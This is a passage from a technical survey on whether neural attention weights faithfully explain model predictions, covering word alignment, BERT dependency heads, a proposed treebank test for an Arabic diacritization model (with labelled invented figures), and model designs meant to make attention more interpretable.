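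When Godin and colleagues considered only runs of neighbouring letters, the morpheme was in the top two in 76% to 93% of cases across the three languages. When they allowed any combination of letters, the figure was more than 67% for Spanish and Swedish and more than 50% for Finnish. These are good results, since for a six-letter word with a two-letter ending, a random ranking would succeed 40% of the time with neighbouring letters and 13% with any combination. A harder baseline would be to always choose the end of the word, where much of the grammar in these languages is marked. That rule would find the *s* of *económicas* but miss the *a*. They don't report how well it would do overall.

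The two networks were almost equally accurate (94.8% and 95.1% in Finnish), but they sometimes relied on different letters. In the Finnish *olivat*, "were", the *i* marks the past tense. The convolutional network scored *i* highest, while the LSTM scored *v* highest, which belongs to the ending for "they", and still predicted the past tense. In the Swedish plural *kronor*, the convolutional network's highest-scoring pair of letters was the ending *-or*, which the LSTM ranked second, after *k* and *r*.

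Some of the disagreements with the annotators were sensible. Both networks used the Swedish suffix *-na* as a sign of the plural, while the annotators assigned the plural to other letters. The suffix is a reliable sign because it appears only after a plural ending. For the Spanish verb *gusta*, "likes", the convolutional network treated the final *a* as evidence of a feminine word and the stem *gust* as evidence against, and correctly assigned no gender. Attention weights couldn't show evidence against a label in this way because they are never negative.

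### Attention and word alignment

Bahdanau and colleagues had only four sentence pairs to show that attention resembles word alignment. Later researchers used sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words, and calculated the alignment error rate:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of links taken from the map, usually one from each translated word to the source word with the largest weight. S contains the links the annotators were sure of, and P contains those plus the links they considered possible. A perfect alignment scores 0.

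*Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) compared attention with saliency, the product of gradient and word vector. A smoothed version averaged the saliency over 30 copies of the input with random noise added to the word vectors. The table gives error rates for German-to-English translation, in per cent.

| Network | Attention | Saliency | Smoothed saliency |
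|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| LSTM | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

GIZA++, a dedicated alignment program, had an error rate of 21.0%. The translation networks had evidently learned a good deal about alignment that their attention weights did not show. Smoothed saliency was more accurate than attention in all three networks. Without smoothing, saliency was more accurate only in the convolutional network and was far less accurate in the transformer.

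Ding and colleagues also point out a limit that more training would not remove. The network computes its attention before it chooses the next word, so the attention map is the same for every candidate word. If two candidates correspond to different source words, the map can't be the right alignment for both. D2 has the same limit, since a letter's weights are identical for damma and kasra, whereas saliency can differ between labels.

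A map that aligns words badly can also show that the model is making little use of the source sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, studied a German-to-English transformer whose best layer had an alignment error rate of 47.7%. In most of the errors, the largest weight was on the marker for the end of the source sentence or on the final full stop. The marker's value vectors had a length of almost zero, so attending to it added almost no information from the German. The model then had to rely on the English words it had already produced. After "ladies and", for example, it can predict "gentlemen" with little information from the German.

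The pattern across word classes supports this account. The model gave the end tokens more than half the weight for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, which often follow from the preceding English, but for only 6.8% of numerals, which don't. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced the mechanism in detail for only one sentence, so it is less certain how well it explains individual predictions in other sentences. When they ignored the end tokens and used the largest remaining weight, the error rate fell to 39.3%.

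Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, recommend the same kind of filter for NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages. They delete the weights on end markers, language tags and punctuation, then rescale the rest to sum to 1. Before filtering, only 9% to 17% of the model's cross-attention fell on ordinary words when it translated English into four African languages. Filtering makes the heatmap easier to read, but it hides how little of the attention the map describes. Their main evidence of improvement is a similarity score that rose from 36.7% to 70.7%. The score compares the weights with an even distribution, not with human alignments, so it doesn't show that the filtered maps align words better.

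Attention ranks higher in a newer study. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, argue that human alignments only approximate how information flows through a translation model. They instead extracted maps from pretrained models and used them to guide the attention of an untrained model. For translation from German, French and Arabic into English, attention maps were among the three kinds that helped most, while saliency and integrated gradients helped less.

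However, a map can help a second model without explaining the first. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025), a smaller study by the same group, found that attention maps raised the BLEU score for French-to-English translation from 28.79 to 40.00. A map that only linked French and English words of the same part of speech raised it to 43.46, although it contained no information about the pretrained model's reasoning. The maps also depended on the finished translation, so they could reveal part of the answer.

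### Grammatical parents and nearby words

Ding and colleagues warned against judging explanations by word alignment because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They suggested grammatical agreement as a clearer test. For case endings, a dependency treebank is the natural source of correct answers. It is a collection of sentences in which linguists have linked each word to its grammatical parent.

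Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested BERT's 144 attention heads this way on English news text. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of the grammatical parent. They compared the heads' accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. For each relation, they used the distance that gave the rule its highest accuracy.

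| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Determiner of a noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object of a verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |

The head for nouns that modify nouns scored 70.4%, which is not evidence of grammar because a rule that ignores the words did at least as well (last column). The result for direct objects is much stronger. But all the scores in the middle column are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of 144 heads for that relation. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) extracted whole trees from the weights and found that the trees did not beat a positional baseline for adjectives or adverbs.

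Attention also tends to favour neighbouring words. In *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?*, Wang, Cui and Zhang (2020) averaged the attention from each character over the characters of each nearby word. In the heads with the strongest weights, attention was highest for the previous word and declined with distance. A map that favours neighbours will often pick the right word in any language that puts grammatical parents next to their dependents.

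### A treebank test for D2

Nobody appears to have published the full comparison with Arabic grammar that AlKhamissi and colleagues left to future work, for D2 or any other diacritization model. The basic test is to count how often the letter carrying a case ending gives its largest attention weight to the governing word, and to compare that count with the score for always choosing the previous word.

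Traditional Arabic grammar suits this test because it explains case endings through governance, a relation between one governing and one governed element. *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) gives the example of a verb that puts its object into the accusative. But treebanks differ on some links. According to *I3rab* (Halabi, Fayyoumi and Awajan, 2020), existing treebanks of modern Arabic treat the verb as the main word of a sentence wherever it stands. The I3rab treebank follows traditional grammar and treats the first word as the main word, even if it is a noun. An attention map could therefore match one treebank but not the other. It would be safest to start with the links that the treebanks share and report the others separately.

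Genre is another difficulty, since D2 was trained on classical texts and most Arabic treebanks contain modern ones. A treebank of the Quran would be a closer match, but classical religious works quote the Quran so often that D2's training data may include many of the verses.

The count should include only words that have a case ending, which make up about 46.8% of words in the test portion of the Penn Arabic Treebank, according to *Improving Arabic Diacritization by Learning to Diacritize and Translate* (2021). It also has to leave out endings whose governing word the attention can't reach. For example, Arabic attaches the preposition *li* ("to") to the following noun, so "to his house" is a single written word. Treebanks split it into parts, but a letter in D2 can't attend to its own word, so the letters of the noun can't attend to *li*.

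The following figures are invented. Suppose that 1,000 case endings remain, and that the governing word comes immediately before the noun or adjective in 700 of them. Two versions of D2, trained from different random seeds, give these results:

| Position of governing word | Endings | First map correct | Second map correct | Previous-word rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately before | 700 | 690 | 540 | 700 |
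| Elsewhere | 300 | 30 | 180 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 720 | 700 |

Both maps agree with the treebank 72% of the time, only slightly more than the 70% scored by a rule that always picks the previous word. When the governing word is not the previous word, the first map finds it 10% of the time and the second 60%. The first map shows little more than a preference for the previous word, while the second captures something about grammar but makes more mistakes with adjacent words.

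A significance test on the totals would make matters worse, because it would favor the less interesting map. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results, uses only the endings on which either the map or the rule is correct, but not both. The first map is correct on 30 of these and the rule on 10, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.002). The second map is correct on 180 and the rule on 160, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.28). The result to report is the score on non-adjacent governing words, broken down by grammatical relation as Clark and colleagues did. Fixed distances, such as two words back, would be a fair baseline for these cases.

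Some Arabic phrases allow an even sharper comparison. *Arabic Diacritic Recovery Using a Feature-Rich biLSTM Model* (2020) discusses *kAn Alm&tmr AltAsE*, literally "was the-conference the-ninth". If the phrase means "the conference was the ninth", the last word ends in *a* because of the verb *kAn*. If it begins a longer sentence about "the ninth conference", the last word is an adjective and ends in *u*, like the noun before it. If a map puts more weight on the verb in the first reading and on the noun in the second, a preference for nearby words can't explain the difference, because the distances are the same in both.

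### When agreement misleads

Even a high score on distant words would not prove that D2 used the attention to produce the ending, because the map could match the grammar while the information that determined the ending came through the bypass path.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, found a related gap between how well saliency scores agree with grammar and how consistent they are. They tested agreement with grammar by checking whether the scores for a verb's number ranked a noun of the same number above every noun of the other number. To measure consistency, they replaced the nouns with others of the same number, which should leave the explanation much the same, and correlated the scores before and after. The table shows their results for an LSTM language model on constructed sentences where it predicted the right number.

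| Method | Agreement with grammar | Correlation after replacing nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 37.1% | 0.532 |
| Smoothed gradient | 95.1% | 0.481 |
| Integrated gradients | 94.1% | 0.736 |

Smoothing made the explanations look far more grammatical but slightly less stable, and two methods with almost the same grammatical score differed widely in stability. The grammatical score therefore can't replace a measure of stability. Stability is itself only a proxy for faithfulness, since a model may really treat two singular nouns differently.

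A map that disagrees with the grammar may still be faithful to the model, so disagreement alone is not a reason to dismiss it. Ding and Koehn give an example that begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". Their model correctly predicted that a singular verb would come next, but all three saliency methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. The model may have relied on the wrong noun and been right only because that noun was also singular. If so, the explanation is faithful, and rejecting it would discard evidence of a shortcut. D2's map for "archery", which puts most of its weight on an earlier object in the same case, may be another example.

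Wrong predictions need a different scoring rule. When the model chose the wrong verb form, Ding and Koehn counted an explanation as correct if it ranked a misleading noun highest. The treebank test could likewise count a map as correct if it gives the most weight to the nearby word that would have justified the ending D2 predicted. In the error with "and his like", that is the word just before "and". A large weight on that word would not match the treebank, but it would still be a useful clue to what went wrong.

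Finding out which explanation is right requires changing the governing word. In "the conference was the ninth", replacing *kAn* with the particle *inna*, "indeed", changes the correct ending of "ninth" from *a* to *u*. If D2's prediction also changes from *a* to *u*, D2 uses the governing word, even if the map gives that word little weight. If the map highlights *kAn* but the predicted ending stays the same after the replacement, the map's agreement with the grammar is little evidence of how D2 chose the ending.

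## Designing models whose attention is easier to trust

D2's attention map is hard to interpret partly because of how AlKhamissi and colleagues built the network. The network's word vectors already contain information about neighbouring words, and context can reach a letter without passing through the attention. The designer of a new model can change both, though most such changes reduce accuracy or speed.

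### Keeping the vectors distinct

After finding that LSTM states tend to point the same way, Mohankumar and colleagues built two networks that push them apart. Their orthogonal LSTM computes each new state ĥ_t as usual, then removes the part that lies along the sum of all earlier states, h̄_t:

h_t = ĥ_t − ((ĥ_t · h̄_t) / (h̄_t · h̄_t)) h̄_t

If the earlier states sum to (1, 0) and the new state is (0.9, 0.4), only (0, 0.4) remains. Their diversity LSTM adds λ times the states' conicity to the training loss, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5, instead of changing the states directly. The table gives accuracy, with conicity in brackets.

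| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 89.5% (0.69) | 88.5% (0.08) | 88.7% (0.18) |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 92.3% (0.61) | 92.0% (0.08) | 87.1% (0.12) |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 78.2% (0.56) | 77.0% (0.12) | 76.5% (0.27) |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | 40.1% (0.48) | 40.2% (0.05) | 56.1% (0.21) |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.1% (0.45) | 58.2% (0.06) | 54.3% (0.07) |

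Film reviews are a weak test of whether the remedies reduce accuracy, because a network that reads each word separately also gets 88.3% of them right. Context matters far more for the news questions, on which such a network scores 37.4%, and both remedies lowered accuracy there. But the two-fact questions also need context, and the orthogonal LSTM gained 16 points on them. It is hard to predict from these results how the remedies would affect accuracy on Arabic case endings.

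In the new networks, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more, and removing the highest-weighted states usually changed the decision sooner. The shuffling result follows almost directly from the design, since reweighting dissimilar states is more likely to change their average. It also doesn't show that each state represents its own word, because a state could mainly encode the previous word and still differ from all the others.

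Gradients with respect to the input words are better evidence, because such a shift would make them agree less with the attention weights. Their average correlation with the attention weights rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews and from 0.19 to 0.58 for recognising paraphrased questions, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to pick a small set of words from which each model could still make its prediction. In short film reviews, the share of attention on these words rose from 35% to 62%, although the program picked fewer of them. In Amazon reviews, attention on the chosen words rose from 35% to 40%, but their share of the text rose from 16% to 24%, so each chosen word received less attention relative to an average word than before.

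People preferred the diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 62% to 99% of the examples they judged, depending on the task. This is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible. Much of the preference may come from reduced attention to punctuation, whose share of attention on Yelp fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

### Tying each vector to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, went after the link between word and vector directly. They point out that training a classifier gives an LSTM no reason to remember the word it has just read, unless that word helps with the label. If e_t is the embedding of word t, their two simplest remedies put it back into the state:

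h_t = [rnn(e_t); e_t]  or  h_t = rnn(e_t) + e_t

A third adds a penalty for drifting away from the word, averaged over the T words of the text:

(δ/T) Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖²

The last approach hides 15% of the words during training and has the same encoder predict them from the rest of the sentence, alongside its main task.

Putting the embedding back guarantees that the word is present in its vector, but the vector still contains context, and the classifier may rely on the context alone. The penalty does reduce the context, but with a very large δ, each state would equal its embedding and the network would read each word in isolation. Predicting hidden words also pushes each state to represent the word at its own position, but less directly, since the state at a hidden position can come only from its neighbours.

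Tutek and Šnajder conclude that their findings make attention more credible as a faithful explanation of recurrent models. They count it in a model's favour if altering its attention weights changes its decisions. This is reasonable, because fewer alternative attention maps then fit the same prediction. Their definition of faithfulness is more doubtful, because they call a map faithful if most of its weight falls on words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility.

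### Fewer words with any weight

Softmax never gives a permitted word a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax, a replacement from 2016, subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing τ so that the weights still sum to 1:

weight_i = max(0, s_i − τ)

For the scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the invented example, τ is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. The heatmap now highlights only one word, but the model has also changed. The attention contributes 0.2 to the gap between damma and kasra instead of −0.067, because the second word now has zero weight.

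When sparse attention leaves only one word, that word's vector is still as mixed with information from other words as before, so a sparse map can make the model appear to depend on one word when it depends on many. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), Meister and colleagues tested how closely input words relate to the vectors at their positions. Across three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship, with or without sparse attention. They also could not trace sparse weights to a small set of influential words by other methods, and they suggest that sparsity may even make attention less useful for understanding a model.

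Hard attention goes further and predicts each output from one position. Wu and Cotterell (2019) applied it to tasks such as inflecting a word or converting its spelling to sounds, where input and output run in roughly the same order. Their model requires the chosen position a_i to stay put or move forward, and it adds up the probability of the output over every permitted alignment:

p(y | x) = Σ_a Π_i p(y_i | a_i, y_{<i}, x) · p(a_i | a_{i−1}, y_{<i}, x)

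Dynamic programming computes this sum exactly and efficiently. The constraint did not reduce accuracy on inflection, where the model set a new state of the art. Its alignments are easier to interpret than a soft attention map because each step uses one encoder vector. But that vector still carries context from other input positions, and the earlier outputs y_{<i} can influence the prediction without passing through attention.

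The forward-only rule wouldn't suit D2. If a verb governs two objects and the first is followed by an adjective that takes its case from that object, the attention would have to move from the verb to the first object and then back to the verb. Hard attention without the rule would allow this.

### Closing the bypass path

D2's classifier receives z = [g; f\*], where g describes the letter and f\* comes from the attention. Removing g would leave the classifier to mark a letter using only other words, since the attention excludes the letter's own word. A better option is to keep g but remove the sentence from it. Let e_i be the fastText vector of word i before the word encoder changes it, and let E hold these vectors for all the other words. Then

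g′_{i,j} = g([c_{i,j}; e_i])

f′_{i,j} = W^O(softmax(W^Q(g′_{i,j}) · W^K(X)ᵀ / √d_K) · W^V(E))

z′_{i,j} = [g′_{i,j}; f′_{i,j}]

The vector g′ is now the same in every sentence that contains the word, so it supplies the word's default marks. Anything the sentence adds must come through f′. The values come from E, so each one represents a single word. The keys still come from the contextual vectors in X because fastText vectors contain no information about position. Without the contextual vectors, the attention could not distinguish the preposition before a noun from the same preposition ten words away. Because the keys are contextual, a word can still influence the result by changing the weights of other words, so an occlusion test would still be necessary.

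A drawback of this design is that a preposition would have the same value vector in every sentence and for every letter. With a linear classifier, it would favour kasra on the first letter of a noun as much as on the last, unless attention gave the preposition less weight for the first letter. A nonlinear classifier could combine the preposition with the letter's position, but then the contributions would no longer add up exactly.

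Nobody appears to have measured how the change would affect D2's accuracy. The redesigned network's error rate would probably lie between D2's rates with and without the rest of the sentence. The loss of accuracy could be large, because a single attention layer would have to do everything the word encoder now does with context.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison from a much larger model. The researchers trained networks that build each prediction from a list of concepts, plus a residual for whatever the concepts miss. The residual bypasses the part they want to interpret. Removing it from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model lost nearly half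 its margin over chance.

They kept the residual but dropped it at random during training, so that the model learned to depend on it less. The same approach would work in D2, where one could sometimes replace the contextual vector f(w)_i in the letter encoder with a projection of e_i during training. The bypass path would remain, but training would encourage the network to use the attention more.

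### Contributions that add up exactly

Other designers have built networks whose outputs are sums from the start. RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues published in 2016, predicts illness from a patient's record, a series of visits that each contain several medical codes. The structure resembles words made of letters. One recurrent network gives each visit j a weight α_j, and another gives it a vector β_j that scales each entry of the visit's embedding. The contribution of code k in visit j to a label is

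α_j · w · (β_j ⊙ e_k) · x_{j,k}

where e_k is the code's embedding, w holds the classifier's weights for the label, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and x_{j,k} is 1 if the code is present and 0 if not. With α_j = 0.5, β_j = (1, −0.5), e_k = (0.4, 0.8) and w = (2, 1), the contribution is 0.2. Adding up the codes gives the visit's contribution, and adding up the visits gives the label's score, apart from a constant.

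RETAIN predicted heart failure about as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network. Its contribution scores are signed and include the values as well as the weights, so they avoid the main faults of a raw attention map. But RETAIN's two recurrent networks compute α and β from the codes, so deleting a code can change the weights of other visits. The contribution formula omits this effect.

Input switched affine networks do without attention. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the nonlinear function from a recurrent network and gave each character x its own matrix W_x and vector b_x:

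h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t−1} + b_{x_t}

The state is then a sum with one term for each character so far. The character at step s contributes

κ_s = W_ro W_{x_t} ⋯ W_{x_{s+1}} b_{x_s}

to the scores for the next character, where W_ro is the output matrix. Adding the terms for the letters of a word gives the word's contribution. After "annual reve", for example, the letters "reve" alone favour *r*, as in "reverse". The contribution of "annual" tips the prediction to *n*, as in "revenue". This is an explanation across levels, from a word to a character, and the arithmetic is exact.

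A character's exact contribution can still differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, *a* has W = 0.5 and b = 1, and *b* has W = 2 and b = −1. After "ab" the state is 1, of which *a* contributes 2 and *b* contributes −1. Deleting *b* leaves the state at 1 because *b* also doubles the state before it, and the formula counts that doubling in *a*'s contribution.

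How well the network predicts text compared with an LSTM depends on the data. On Text8, Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space, the network scored 1.58 bits per character, compared with 1.59 for an LSTM of similar size (lower is better). On a larger collection with capitals, punctuation and other symbols, its best result was 1.36 bits and the LSTM's was 1.1. It also did worse than the LSTM when Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters as the inputs, since each of the 729 pairs then needed its own matrix and the matrices had to be much smaller.

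Arabic has few enough letters for this design, and the network can store one combined matrix and vector for each common word, so it can process the whole word in one step. A diacritizer would need one such network in each direction, because a case ending can depend on later words. It is an open question whether this diacritizer could approach D2's accuracy.

### Training attention on known answers

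If experts know which word a letter should attend to, a designer can add that knowledge to the training loss. For D2, one could use a treebank and add a penalty for every case ending:

loss = diacritic loss − μ log α_parent

Here α_parent is the attention weight on the word's grammatical parent, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The maps would almost certainly look more grammatical. But D2 could keep the penalty low by giving the parent a large weight and a value vector close to zero, while the bypass path continued to determine the ending. Pruthi and colleagues used a similar penalty to move attention away from words that their classifier still relied on.

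Pîslar and Rei (2020), in *Seeing Both the Forest and the Trees*, connect the weights to the answers more tightly. Their network classifies sentences and labels each word, and it has one attention head for each word label, such as "person" or "location". The score a_{ih} between word i and head h has two uses. A softmax across the heads turns a word's scores into probabilities for its label, while the attention weights come from the same scores, normalised across the N words of the sentence:

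α_{ih} = σ(a_{ih}) / Σ_j σ(a_{jh})

The function σ maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. Two words with scores of 5 and 3 get weights of 0.51 and 0.49 once these values are divided by their sum, whereas softmax would give them 0.88 and 0.12. The nearly equal weights suit a sentence with two names, since both are evidence.

A large weight in this network means that the model classifies the word as a person or a location, whereas D2's weights are less informative. Pîslar and Rei add that word labels teach the model to focus on the same evidence as humans, which makes it more explainable. The labels do make the attention map more plausible, but the values still come from a bidirectional LSTM, so the sentence's label may depend on information from other words. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) is more modest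 and refers only to plausibility in its title.

Supervision also makes agreement weaker evidence of how a model works. Once D2 has trained on a treebank, agreement with that treebank, even on new sentences, shows that the attention has learned to parse but reveals little about how the model chooses endings. Pîslar and Rei also trained their network with sentence labels alone and then checked the word labels it produced. Agreement is more informative there because the network was not trained on which words to pick.

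### Learning to read the weights

A designer who can't retrain a model can still change how people read it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the language model as it is and treat the weights of its many attention heads as measurements of unequal quality. They remove parts of the input from a set of examples, record how the output changes, and fit a coefficient θ_h to each head so that

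score_i = Σ_h θ_h α_{h,i}

predicts the effect of removing item i. Suppose one head gives two words weights of 0.7 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Plain averaging puts the first word ahead, 0.40 to 0.35. If the fitted coefficients are 0.2 and 1.5, the scores are 0.29 and 0.92, and the second word is far ahead.

The method was about as accurate as approaches that remove many parts of each new input, and it took much less computation. Once the coefficients are fitted, explaining a new input requires only the attention weights, which the model already computes. But the coefficients are averages over the examples, so a head that matters only in rare constructions may get a small coefficient. Any distortion caused by how the researcher removed the inputs also carries over to the coefficients.

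The basic form of this method would not help D2, because D2 has a single head and multiplying all its weights by one coefficient leaves their order unchanged. One could fit a formula that also includes each word's signed contribution and its distance from the letter, and check it on sentences not used in the fitting.

### Language models built for attribution

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs attempted to build explanations into a model. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Validity requires the model to have trained on the kind of altered input or state that the intervention produces. Occlusion can fail validity even when its scores are calculated correctly.

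Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learned to fill in masked tokens, so a masked word is a familiar input. Between its transformer and its output layer is a module that splits the final vector h into three parts. The score for a token y is then

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, û is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts that the model found for itself, ε is the residual, and W_y holds the output weights for y. Each concept's share of the score is exact. This satisfies agreement for changes made to the concepts at that point in the network, but it doesn't explain how the input words activated them.

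After the main stages of training, the two sets of concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the three terms. This figure includes the concepts without names, so it is less impressive than it sounds.

There is less evidence for the attribution to input words. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the change in the score when a mask replaces it, but they calculate it with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. They describe the path from mask to token as one that the model was trained on, but training covers only the two ends of that path, and the blends in between never occur as inputs. Their four measures of interpretability all concern concepts, so they don't show how well the token scores meet the paper's own condition of agreement.

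The module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that in smaller models it shifted the curve relating performance to computation by a small, fixed amount. Preparation was demanding because they had to label more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and there is no 8-billion-parameter version of Steerling without the module, so it remains uncertain how much the module lowers performance at this size. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA, which also learned by filling in masked text.

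Masking is the part of this recipe that would transfer most easily to D2. If the share of masked words varied from none to nearly all during training, a test could validly mask the whole context, not just a word or two. But masking too many words can harm the model. Steerling-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall midway through its first stage of training, as the typical share of masked tokens passed one half. In a later comparison, the model scored 41.6% with evenly varied masking and 28.0% when about 80% of the tokens were typically masked.
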